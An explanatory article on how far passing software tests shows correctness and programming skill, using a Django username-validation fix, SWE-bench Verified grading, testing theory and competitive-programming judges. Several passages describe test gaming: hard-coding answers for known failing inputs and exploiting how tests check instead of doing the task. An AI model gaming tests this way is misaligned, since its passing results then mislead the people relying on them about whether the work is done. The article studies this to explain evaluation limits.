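# What software tests can and cannot verify about programming skill

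## Tests, specifications and the argument from passing tests to skill

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers collect tests in a suite and rerun it after each change, which takes a computer minutes, while checking by hand might take a person days. Programming contests also use tests to rank entrants, some employers use them to screen applicants, and AI companies advertise new models by the share of programming tasks on which the model's code passed. These uses rest on the argument that anyone who reliably writes programs that pass good tests is an expert programmer.

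### One function and three tests

Most websites restrict the characters in a username. The Python function below does this with a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. It is a simplified version of code in Django, a widely used framework for building websites.

```python
import re

def valid_username(name):
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+$", name) is not None

def test_plain_name():
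    assert valid_username("joe") == True

def test_apostrophe():
    assert valid_username("o'connell") == False

def test_space():
    assert valid_username("jean marc") == False
```

The pattern allows one or more characters between the start (`^`) and end (`$`) of the text, and each must be a letter, digit, underscore or one of the symbols `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. The three tests are a small test suite, in which each `assert` line stops with an error unless the function gives the expected answer.

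Testers call whatever decides the expected answer the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Here the oracle is the `True` or `False` that the programmer stored in each test, but it could also be a trusted second program or a person looking at the output. The paper compares real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The paper notes that, in general, no oracle has both properties.

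Whether a program is correct depends on its specification, the statement of what it must do. Robert Grosse's report in Django's public bug tracker, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, specifies that usernames may contain only alphanumeric characters and the four symbols `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. Even this short specification is incomplete, because it omits the underscore, which the validator's pattern allows and Django's own error message lists as permitted. Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners seldom write specifications, so testers often rely on informal expectations.

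All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break, so the function accepts "joe" followed by a line break, a name that looks the same as "joe" on a web page. This is a false pass, in which tests accept a wrong program. The opposite error, in which tests reject an acceptable program, is a false fail. The false pass here happened because the suite lacks the input that would have exposed the fault, not because of the oracle, whose three stored answers are all right.

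To repair the function, a programmer replaces `$` with `\Z`, which in Python matches only at the end of the string, and adds a fourth test in which "joe" plus a line break must give `False`. The test stays in the suite as a regression test, to catch any later change that brings the fault back. If the person making the repair cannot see the fourth test while working, it is a hidden test. Examiners hide tests because an author who can read them can write code that handles only those inputs.

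### From request to merge

The fault was real, and Django's repair of it shows what a production project relies on besides its test suite. Grosse's report explained the cause and proposed a pattern with `\A` at the start and `\Z` at the end. The ticket then moved to "Accepted". Under Django's guide to handling reports, *Triaging tickets*, only someone other than the reporter can accept a ticket, and that person should reproduce the problem first. Ryan Schave took on the ticket, and a patch (a proposed change to the existing code) followed. A patch submitted for review is called a pull request.

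Django already had tests for usernames. The Linux distribution Debian keeps a copy of the test file from Django's older 1.11 branch, *test_validators.py*. It tries sixteen names on the two username checks, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Somebody had considered odd characters, since the list includes an Arabic name, a zero-width space and an en dash, but no name on it ends in a line break. A fix therefore needed a new test, which Django's *Submitting patches* calls for in any good patch.

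Many projects run the test suite automatically whenever a pull request arrives, and also have someone review the change. On this pull request, a reviewer named Tim objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the *start* of a name, and the ticket went back with the flag "patch needs improvement". In response, the patch's author checked how Django compiles the pattern and found that `^` and `\A` behave identically there, so a leading line break fails either way. The author put `^` back, kept `\Z`, and cleared the flag, and the ticket was closed as fixed. The pattern in Debian's *validators.py*, from Django 6.0.2, is still `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The matching tests, in Debian's *test_validators.py* for version 6.0.3, now include a name with a trailing line break for each of the two checks, but none with a leading line break, the case Tim had raised.

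Django asks its reviewers to do more than run the tests. They should undo the change and confirm that the new regression test then fails, because a test that passes with or without the fix is no evidence that the fix works. They should also try the patch in a project of their own, attempt to break it, and read the documentation. Finally, they should answer a question that the guide calls fairly subjective, "Are you happy with the patch?", which covers whether the approach makes sense, the scope is right, the names are good and existing users' code will still work. Anyone may review, but only a merger, whom Django's Steering Council appoints by vote, can accept the patch into the main code. This acceptance is called the merge, and the people who decide on it are a project's maintainers. Code from AI systems goes through the same process. Under Django's *Submitting contributions*, contributors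 must verify such code and make sure that it passes the full test suite, and automated AI reviews "do not replace human review".

### How SWE-bench Verified grades

Changes like this one supply everything an examiner needs: a description of the problem, the code before the repair, a repair that maintainers accepted, and tests that distinguish the two versions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such material to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for comparing AI systems. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each repair and kept the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. On average, the code to be searched had 438,000 lines, and the human repair changed about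 33 of them.

A smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. The screening removed about two-thirds of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest. These are real repairs from the same twelve projects, with nearly half from Django, and most are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer under fifteen minutes and another 52% under an hour.

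The username repair is among them, as task `django__django-11099`. The system being tested is usually a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands by itself to finish a task. It receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair. It does not see the tests that will grade it or the reference solution, which for this task is the patch that Django merged. When the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*, it also gives the agent no network access and deletes the project's later history, where the agent could otherwise look up the human repair.

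When the agent has finished, the graders apply its patch and run two sets of tests.

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and must pass on the new. For the username task these include the cases with a trailing line break.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** worked before and must still work, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. They come from the test files that the original patch touched. In the username task that file deals mostly with passwords.

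A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks solved. In the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues found a median of 51 tests per task to check that existing behaviour still works.

Since only behaviour counts, a solution need not resemble the reference. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) records how one agent handled the username task. It found the two patterns, identified `$` as the cause, and chose `\A` and `\Z`, as Grosse had. Its first two scripts for reproducing the fault crashed because they lacked Django's settings, so it wrote a third that tried the patterns directly and confirmed that the new ones reject a trailing line break. It never ran Django's existing tests. The way the agent worked doesn't affect its grade, and its pattern accepts exactly the same names as the merged one. The benchmark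 keeps only the automatic part of Django's process, so no reviewer asks about leading line breaks or whether anyone is happy with the patch.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. The top score in Vals AI's archived ranking, *SWE-bench Verified*, was 97% in September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores that February, citing faulty tests and the presence of answers in models' training data. The benchmark's grading method remains the clearest example of the argument from passing tests to skill.

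### The program and the programmer

People who cite test results often confuse whether the tests verify that a program does what it should with whether they verify the programmer's skill. The second question also concerns code the programmer hasn't written yet.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers gave Google's model Gemini 3 Flash only the username task's label, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the task and its solution. The model reproduced both changed lines exactly. Those lines are as good a repair as when Django merged them, and the tests confirm that equally well whoever supplies them. But the tests don't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar fault, since it had no need to find this one.

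Conversely, a test suite might miss faults in individual programs and still rank programmers in the right order, provided that those who do well on what the tests cover also tend to do well on the rest. Similarly, a driving examiner sees a learner on only a few streets but still learns something about how that person drives elsewhere. Reading the tests more closely will not show whether performance carries over in this way, because that depends on the people and AI systems being tested.

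People nonetheless move from test results to claims about skill with little comment. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that solving their tasks requires "sophisticated skills and knowledge possessed by experienced software engineers". AI companies make the same inference when they use coding scores to promote new models, as do other companies when they use the scores to choose tools. Ganhotra (2026) complains about both practices in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

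### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A program that passes the tests also behaves as intended on inputs that the tests leave out.
2. The tests cover everything that the users need.
3. Present behaviour is all that matters about code.
4. Whoever reliably writes such programs has programming expertise.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the program and lead from "it passes" to "it is good code". Premise 4 leads from good code to a conclusion about its author. Whether premises 1 and 2 are open to evidence depends on what "good tests" means. If it means tests that catch every fault and cover every need, both premises are true by definition, and the dispute is over whether anyone can write such tests and how anyone would know. If it means the kind of tests that careful projects actually have, both premises are claims about the world, and evidence can count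 against them.

Premise 1 generalises from sixteen usernames to every name that anyone could type. "What a passed test suite proves" examines its logic. The section on competitive programming covers the setting most favourable to premise 1, and also to premise 2, because a contest problem states its whole task in advance. The sections on wrong programs that pass and on security test premise 1 against production code. In the security section, an attacker picks the inputs.

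Premise 2 is about what the tests require. Django's new test cases require that nobody can register a name ending in a line break, but they don't specify what should happen to an account that already has one. The section on unstated requirements and what maintainers reject covers needs like this, which a competent contributor should notice even though nobody wrote them down.

Under premise 3, two programs that behave alike are equally good. Django's file contains the username pattern twice, once for each check, and anyone who changes the rule must remember to change both copies. Under this premise, the duplication is not a defect as long as both copies are right today. The section on maintainability and design discusses this problem. The sections on stronger automatic checks and on review by people cover how much those methods can catch of what ordinary tests miss under premises 1 to 3.

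The section on what passing tests shows about skill discusses premise 4. It is the only one of the four premises that could be false even if every program in question were flawless, as the recited username patch was.

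## What a passed test suite proves

Premise 1 is that a program which passes its tests also behaves as intended on other inputs. The faulty username function is a counterexample, because it passed all three of its tests. A defender of the premise can reply that three tests are very few, or that they were badly chosen. So the question is whether more or better tests would make the inference safe.

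### Trying every input

The computer scientist Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. A tester could in principle try all 2^54 pairs of such numbers, about 18 quadrillion, but at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, this would have taken more than 10,000 years.

The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. A tester can only take samples, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show such a device to be correct while treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. His maxim that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" follows from this argument. His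 remedy was to look inside the box, and to structure programs so that people can reason about all inputs at once.

Modern computers could test all 2^54 multiplications in Dijkstra's example. A processor core that does a billion multiplications per second would take about seven months, and a thousand such cores would take five hours. But computers now routinely multiply numbers of 64 binary digits, which form 2^128 pairs, and the same thousand cores would need about ten billion billion years to test those. Testing every possible text input is also impractical. Even if usernames had exactly ten characters, all from the 128 in the basic ASCII set, there would be 65,536 times as many usernames as multiplications in Dijkstra's example.

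Dijkstra's only objection to trying every case is the time it takes, so his argument leaves an exception for programs with few possible inputs. His notes don't spell out this exception, but the software writer Hillel Wayne does in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Testing every input in a limited range likewise proves the function correct for that range. For example, testing a date function on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million dates, rules out bugs for all the dates that people care about. Wayne adds that tests can complete a proof. The tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each class.

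Without such a proof, the tester has to assume that a program treats similar inputs alike. People often make this assumption about physical tools, and are usually right. In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, Dijkstra contrasts a program with a hammer, which responds smoothly to changes in the swing, so its user can learn from experience what it will do. Programs typically take sequences of characters, and their intended reactions are rarely smooth. For example, "joe" and "joe" plus a line break differ by one character, but a correct program must accept one and reject the other.

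### When a few tests are enough

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, worked out when a limited set of tests does show the absence of errors. Their theorem is about the criterion by which a tester selects inputs, and it uses two definitions:

- A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that the program either passes every such set or fails every one.
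- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes an error.

If a program passes a single test set chosen by a reliable and valid criterion, it has no errors. Suppose the program did have an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some test set that satisfies the criterion. Because the criterion is also reliable, the program would then fail every such set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

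The faulty username function shows how a criterion can have one property without the other. "Pick any sixteen names" is valid, since some sets of sixteen include a name with a trailing line break, but it is not reliable, since most sets don't. "Pick sixteen names made up only of letters" is reliable, because the function passes every such set, but it is not valid. "Include a permitted name followed by a line break" is both, but only someone who already suspected the fault would think of it.

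This difficulty is general, because whether a criterion is reliable depends on what is wrong with the program, which is what the tester wants to find out. Each repair also changes the program and can make a reliable criterion unreliable. If the person who repaired the username function had accidentally dropped the underscore from the pattern, a test set built around line breaks could easily miss the mistake. William Howden proved in 1976 that no mechanical procedure can produce, for every program, a finite test set that is sure to expose its errors. Trying every input is always reliable and valid, but Dijkstra had ruled that method out. In practice, then, showing that a small test set is sufficient requires much the same understanding of the program as proving it correct.

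### Knowing the right answer

All this assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong result. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker (1982) called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right answer is possible in theory but too hard in practice. People write some of these programs, such as simulations of next week's weather, because they don't know the answer. Others produce too much output for anyone to check it all. Testers call the difficulty of telling whether a result is right the oracle problem.

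Exhaustive testing also needs a source of correct answers. Testing all of Dijkstra's multiplications would require 18 quadrillion correct products to compare the results with. Those would have to come from a second multiplier, which could have faults of its own. Weyuker calls a separately written program for the same task a "pseudo-oracle". If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but even if they agree, both may still be wrong in the same way, for instance because both programmers misread the same sentence of the specification.

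A tester who doesn't know the exact answer can sometimes recognise an impossible one. Few people know the sine of 1.2345, but a program that returns a value above 1 for it has a fault. A check like this is a partial verifier, which reliably catches some failures of a requirement but cannot detect others.

### Where false passes and false fails come from

Coding benchmarks have a ready-made pseudo-oracle in the reference solution. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, used it to build a tool that audits benchmark results, and their account of the problem gives false passes and false fails a definite place. They distinguish the behaviour that the tests check, B(T), the behaviour that the task description requires, B(P), and the behaviour that the reference solution shows, B(G). In a well-made task, each set lies inside the next:

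B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check part of what the task requires. The reference solution meets all the requirements and also includes choices by its author that the task doesn't require, such as the exact wording of an error message.

A passing program is guaranteed to agree with the task only on B(T), so the fault in a false pass lies in the part of B(P) outside B(T). Names with a trailing line break were in that part before Django's repair, and the new test cases added them to B(T). To prove that a submission is a false pass, Yao and colleagues look for a "witness", a new test of something the task requires, which the reference solution passes and the submission fails.

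False fails occur when the tests check something that the task doesn't require. The three username tests do this because they require `True` or `False`, while the specification doesn't state what kind of value the function should return. If a programmer leaves out `is not None` and simply returns the result of `re.match`, the function returns a "match object" for a good name and `None` for a bad one. Any code that uses `if valid_username(name)` still works, because Python treats the match object as true and `None` as false. But neither of them *equals* `True` or `False`, so all three tests fail.

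| | Tests check the behaviour | Tests don't check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Task requires it** | Tests catch a fault | A fault leads to a false pass |
| **Task doesn't require it** | A harmless difference leads to a false fail | A harmless difference has no effect |

The boundary of B(P) is the hardest to draw, because some requirements are only implied, and what a description implies depends on what its reader already knows. Yao and colleagues blame the description rather than the submissions if more than half of the AI models they tested leave out an unstated behaviour. They admit that this rule can go wrong, since models may share a misreading, or may recognise a requirement but skip it because tests give no credit for it. The reference solution can also lack a behaviour that the task requires. It then fails a valid test of that behaviour, and an auditor who trusts the reference discards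 the test.

### How many passes rule out a given failure rate

Testers who can't try every input can still estimate how often a program fails. Let *p* be its failure rate, the share of inputs in real use for which it gives a wrong result. A program passes a test on one randomly drawn input with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *N* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. To rule out failure rates above 0.001 at 95% confidence, *N* must be so large that a program with that rate would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time:

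0.999^*N* ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below 0.001 takes 2,995 tests without a single failure. The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. Even a rate of 0.001 is poor for many purposes. On a website with a million logins a day, it means a thousand failures daily.

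By the same formula, passing on sixteen usernames rules out only failure rates above 17%. Passing SWE-bench's median of 51 tests for existing behaviour would rule out rates above 5.7%. Both figures overstate how much the tests prove, because nobody drew these inputs at random from real use.

Programmers pick test inputs by hand because it finds faults faster. Suppose one registration in a million ends in a line break. A random sample of 2,995 registrations would have about a 0.3% chance of including one, while a tester who thinks of line breaks needs a single test. But the formula doesn't apply to hand-picked inputs, because how often each kind appears in the test suite doesn't reflect how often it appears in real use. Passing three thousand tests on strange names doesn't show how often the function fails on ordinary ones. If the same person wrote the code and chose the tests, any case they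 didn't think of will be missing from both. Hand-picked tests may also be harder than real use, in which case the program fails less often than the formula suggests, but the formula can't show how much less.

The bound also fails if someone selected the program because it passed. If twenty programs each have a failure rate of exactly 0.001, and each runs on its own 2,995 random inputs, each has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Someone who tests all twenty and presents one that passed therefore can't claim that this process would rarely let through a program this bad.

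Repeated revision can do more damage, because a programmer who sees which input failed can add code for just that input. In the extreme case, a program that stores the 2,995 expected answers passes every time, whatever it does with other inputs. Drawing new inputs after the last revision makes the bound valid again. Hidden tests offer some of the same protection, but less if the programmer can submit repeatedly and learn from each result.

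### The same pass from different authors

The probability that the program is good also depends on how often its author gets things right, so it isn't the 95%, even when the bound holds. Suppose every correct attempt passes a test suite, and 5% of wrong attempts pass too. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts by each of two authors.

| Correct attempts | Correct and passing | Wrong but passing | Share of passing programs that are correct |
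|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

A correct program is twenty times as likely to pass the tests as a wrong one, so a pass multiplies by twenty the odds that either author's program is correct. The odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83%, for the stronger author and from 1:99 to about 1:5 for the weaker one. For the weaker author's passing programs to also be correct 83% of the time, the suite would have to pass only about 0.2% of wrong attempts.

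This matters when people use tests as a filter, for example by having an AI model write solutions to a very hard problem until one passes. More attempts make a pass more likely, but if only 1% of attempts are correct, the program that passes is still wrong five times out of six.

Passing tests reliably is evidence of skill even if we don't already know how good the author is, so the argument from tests to skill is not circular. Interpreting a single pass does require that knowledge, but the argument is about an author's pass rate over many attempts. Neither author in the example passes reliably, since the stronger one passes 24% of the time and the weaker one about 6%. If *c* is the share of attempts that are correct and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that pass, the overall pass rate is *c* + *f*(1 − *c*), so we can calculate *c* from the pass rate if we know *f*. If *f* is 5%, an author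 who passes 90% of the time writes a correct program in about 89% of attempts, and more than 99% of that author's passing programs are correct.

The reply works only if *f* is known and well below 100%. The audit by Yao and colleagues implies that *f* is about 26% across five coding benchmarks, if every submission that failed was really wrong. At that rate, an author who passes half the tasks is right on only about a third of all the tasks. Even for the same test suite, *f* varies with the author, because a nearly correct program is more likely to pass than a wild guess. Test gaming, which means passing the tests by exploiting how they check instead of doing the task, can push *f* towards 100%. The pass rate then approaches 100% whatever the author's skill.

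### Lower risk instead of certainty

Defenders of testing can object that this holds tests to a standard that no method meets. Wayne points out that even a machine-checked proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, which may be wrong or may rest on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. Wayne also considers testing more robust than proof, because even a little testing may find a real bug. A test takes a programmer minutes or hours to write and a computer almost no time to repeat, and users won't run into the faults it finds.

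This is a convincing case for writing tests, but it replaces premise 1, which is false as a general rule, with the weaker claim that a program which passes is less likely to fail on other inputs than one about which nothing is known. That is often enough for a team deciding whether to release a program, because the team knows its own record, can watch for failures, and can withdraw a bad release. Someone judging a programmer by test results needs to know how *much* less likely failure has become. That depends on how many wrong programs the suite lets through, which can't be found by running the same suite again.

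## Competitive programming, where hidden tests almost define correctness

In a programming contest, entrants have a few hours to write programs that solve a set of short problems. The organisers' server, called an online judge, runs each program on hidden tests and returns a verdict without anyone reading the code. The inference from passing tests to skill is strongest in contests, because organisers choose problems for which tests can check nearly everything that counts. Contests are also useful for measuring how many wrong programs a test suite accepts, because hundreds of people submit programs for the same task.

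### A task with nothing left to guess

Suppose a contest sets this problem:

> Coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. Given a whole number *N* from 1 to 100,000, print the smallest number of coins that add up to *N*. The time limit is one second and the memory limit is 256 megabytes.

The problem statement covers every input that a test may contain and defines one correct answer for each. If it limits the input to positive integers, for example, contestants don't have to handle zero or the word "twelve". Ordinary software projects rarely have such a complete specification.

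The time limit lets the judge test the efficiency of an algorithm without anyone reading it. The last coin added is worth 1, 3 or 4, so the smallest number of coins for *N*, written *f*(*N*), follows from the answers for smaller amounts:

*f*(*N*) = 1 + min(*f*(*N* − 1), *f*(*N* − 3), *f*(*N* − 4)), where *f*(0) = 0 and negative amounts don't count

A program that applies this rule directly recomputes the answers for the same small amounts over and over. For *N* = 100 it makes about 10^21 calls to itself, which would take more than 30,000 years at a billion calls a second. A program that starts at 1 and stores each answer needs only a few steps per amount, and reaches 100,000 well within the second. Both programs would eventually print the right number, but only the one that stores its answers passes.

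According to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017), a judge checks on each test that the program ran without errors, stayed within the problem's resource limits, and produced output that follows the rules in the problem definition. Premise 2, that the tests cover everything the users need, is nearly true by design, because the problem statement contains all of those needs. Premise 3, that only present behaviour matters, holds by agreement, because everyone throws the program away afterwards. Only premise 1 remains in doubt, because a program that passes might still be wrong on inputs that the tests leave out.

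### Right up to 5 and wrong at 6

Many people make change by always taking the largest coin that fits. A contestant might write that down as a program:

```python
def fewest_coins(n):
    count = 0
    for coin in (4, 3, 1):
        count += n // coin
        n = n % coin
    return count
```

Repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits always makes an amount with the fewest coins when the coins are worth 1, 2, 5 and 10, so a contestant has good reason to trust the method. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, however, it uses three coins to make 6 (4 + 1 + 1) when two are enough (3 + 3).

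| Amount | Largest coin first | Fewest coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 + 1 | 4 + 1 |
| 6 | 4 + 1 + 1 | 3 + 3 |

The function is right again for 7, 8 and 9 but wrong for 10, where it uses four coins when three would do. From 6 upwards, it fails on every amount that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which is a quarter of all amounts. A test with ten randomly chosen amounts would miss the fault about 6% of the time, and one with thirty would almost never miss it.

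Random tests do well here because the fault is common. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which random tests do badly. The program receives a tree, a branching structure in which every node except the root hangs from one other node, and must add up the lengths of the paths from every node to the root. The obvious method walks each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and this takes on the order of a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about five billion. A random generator will practically never produce a chain, so someone has to include one deliberately.

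### How setters build a test set

The people who write contest problems, known as setters, write both the test inputs and a *validator*, a program that checks whether each input obeys the limits in the problem statement. For the coin problem, the validator would only check that *N* is a whole number from 1 to 100,000. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, a problem that asks for tasks to be put in an order that respects their dependencies. No such order exists if two tasks depend on each other, so the validator must search the input for such loops. Setters can make mistakes even at the highest level, and *CodeContests+* notes that one problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, had an incorrect test case.

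The expected answers usually come from the setter's reference solution, which may itself be wrong. Setters can guard against this by writing a second, brute-force program that is slow but hard to get wrong, and comparing the two on many small inputs. For the coin problem, the brute-force program could be the one that applies the rule for *f*(*N*) directly. A contributor to *Is it possible to hack authors' solutions?*, a discussion on the contest site Codeforces, points out that this comparison also exposes faults in the setter's solution. The brute-force program is a pseudo-oracle in Weyuker's sense, and a better one than most, because a program built on a different and much simpler method is less likely to share a fault with the reference. It can't check large inputs, though, because it would take too long to run.

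A problem may also have several right answers. If the coin problem asked for the coins themselves, 4 + 4 + 1 and 3 + 3 + 3 would both be correct for 9, and a judge that compared the output with one stored answer would wrongly reject the other. Setters avoid this with a *checker*, a program that tests whether the output meets the problem's requirements. Here it would confirm that the coins are permitted, that they add up to *N*, and that there are no more of them than necessary. Storing all the right answers is often impractical. Wang and colleagues observe that *n* tasks can have up to *n*! valid orders.

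The setter still has to choose inputs that make flawed or slow programs fail, such as 6 to catch the largest-coin method and 100,000 to catch slow programs. On Codeforces, several people share this job. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, quotes a description of the process from the LiveCodeBench Pro team, whose AI benchmark takes many problems from Codeforces. Expert testers, typically from the top 1% of the site's users, invent flawed and inefficient solutions, and the setter has to extend the tests until all of these solutions fail.

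Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem raised the difficulty that choosing a sufficient set of tests requires knowing what is wrong with the program. Competitive programming partly avoids this difficulty because contest problems are small and many people attempt them, so the same wrong ideas recur and an experienced tester can list a good share of them in advance.

### Breaking other people's solutions

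Codeforces relies on contestants to catch the wrong ideas that testers don't anticipate. If a program has passed the tests, another contestant can submit an input on which it fails, which the site calls a "hack". Suppose the programmer who wrote the largest-coin program learns that it fails on 6 and adds a line that returns 2 for that amount. If the official tests include 6 but not 10, 14 or any later failure, the program now passes. A rival who reads the code can see the special case and submit 10.

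The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site for very hard problems, has a similar system (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, *Beyond Problem Solving*, 2026). A validator first checks that the attacker's input is legal. The reference solution then produces the expected output, and the judge compares it with the target program's output. If the target fails, the judge adds the input to the problem's tests and regrades every full-score program. A full score on UOJ is therefore provisional, because an attack on one person's program can also take full marks away from others who made the same mistake.

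*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 successful hacks from Codeforces on 5,578 problems, or about 52 per problem. Contestants don't attack at random, because they lose points for a failed attempt. Hacking is also quite different from adding more tests of the same kind, because a hacker reads the program before choosing an input. Dijkstra recommended examining a program's internal structure in this way.

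Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) remark in *CodeHacker* that finding an input that breaks a program is often as hard as solving the original problem. Some programs compare long texts by computing a short number, called a hash, from each and treating texts with equal hashes as identical. Random tests hardly ever contain two different texts with the same hash, but an attacker who knows the formula can construct such a pair. Shi and colleagues built an automatic attacker that does this. Only about 0.4% of the programs it examined used hashes in this way, and it broke all of those.

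### False passes on official tests

Some wrong programs still get full marks. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and found 3,440 bugs that the judges' tests had missed. They found at least one wrong solution that had passed for 43.4% of the problems.

In *TrickyBugs*, a follow-up that explains the method, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) took their programs from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They first dropped the 48 problems that allow several right answers. For each of the others, they wrote a generator of random legal inputs and ran all the accepted programs on the same hundred new inputs. Where the outputs differed, they took the most common one as right, and checked by hand the cases in which fewer than 95% of the programs agreed. They also removed some programs whose faults came from uninitialised variables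 in C++. This left 3,043 accepted but wrong programs across 324 problems, which had an average of 28 official tests each.

If 43% of problems have accepted at least one wrong program, a setter can't assume that a test set is complete. But this method found only 3,440 bugs among 541,552 solutions, or 0.6%, so by this measure an accepted program was nearly always correct. The true share of wrong programs is probably higher, because a hundred random inputs will miss rare faults, as the chain-shaped tree shows, and comparing outputs doesn't detect programs that are correct but too slow. The majority answer would also be wrong if most contestants made the same mistake. Still, the share would have to be many times larger before an AtCoder acceptance stopped being good evidence that a program is correct.

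*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) gives the example of one of these programs, which was supposed to decide whether three numbers are 5, 7 and 5 in some order. Instead, it checked whether they add up to 17. This gives the right answer for most triples, but the program also accepts 5, 4 and 8. No official test included a wrong triple with that sum.

The example also shows why common measures of test quality don't help much. Testers often measure *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. A program that consists of one comparison has full line coverage after a single test. In *Who Judges the Judge*, the official tests had reached every line in 88.2% of the wrong programs. A stricter measure, the *mutation score*, is the share of small, deliberate changes to a program that the tests detect. The tests had a perfect mutation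 score for 32.5% of the wrong programs. Both measures are based on the existing code, so they can miss faults caused by a missing condition, as these often are.

The tests are less reliable on UOJ, where the problems are harder. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that had full marks on UOJ's current tests, which include all the inputs from earlier hacks, and had AI models look for inputs that would break them. After many attempts per program, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them. The sample deliberately favoured problems with many past hacks, so this figure isn't an estimate for the whole site. Across about thirty problems, the model broke more than 5% of full-score programs. Xu and colleagues attribute gaps like these to contestants' inventiveness, since an unusual approach can fail in ways no setter foresaw.

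With one attempt per program, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, found faults in 44% of the programs that people had already hacked. With repeated attempts, it found faults in 93 of a sample of 100. Xu and colleagues estimated that checking all of UOJ's roughly 100,000 yearly submissions this way would cost about $100,000, while ordinary judging costs under $500.

### Substitute tests in AI datasets

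Discussions of AI and programming cite much higher rates of false passes, but most of these rates are for tests other than the contest sites' own. Developers train and evaluate models on thousands of contest problems, but contest sites generally don't publish their tests, so dataset builders write substitutes. According to a paper by He and colleagues, 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used dataset, are wrong. In another dataset, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass give the right answers but are too slow for the official tests.

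To measure such gaps, He and colleagues submitted AI-written programs to Codeforces to be judged, and ran programs for AtCoder problems on the official tests that AtCoder has released. They compared the verdicts with those from TACO, a dataset whose tests come from a language model, and from HardTests, their own test set. To make HardTests, they asked a model to describe flawed solutions to each problem and write programs that generate inputs that make those solutions fail, much as human testers do. For the hardest problems, the table shows how many of the programs that passed were correct.

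| Author of the programs | Passed TACO's tests | Passed HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 82% |
| Human contestants | 62% | 64% |

The human programs came from a different selection of problems, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The first three rows confirm with real programs that a pass is weaker evidence of correctness when it comes from a weaker author, as the previous section showed with two invented authors. Weaker authors also make more of the mistakes that these tests miss. Small tests rarely reveal slowness, and 30% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the humans' wrong programs.

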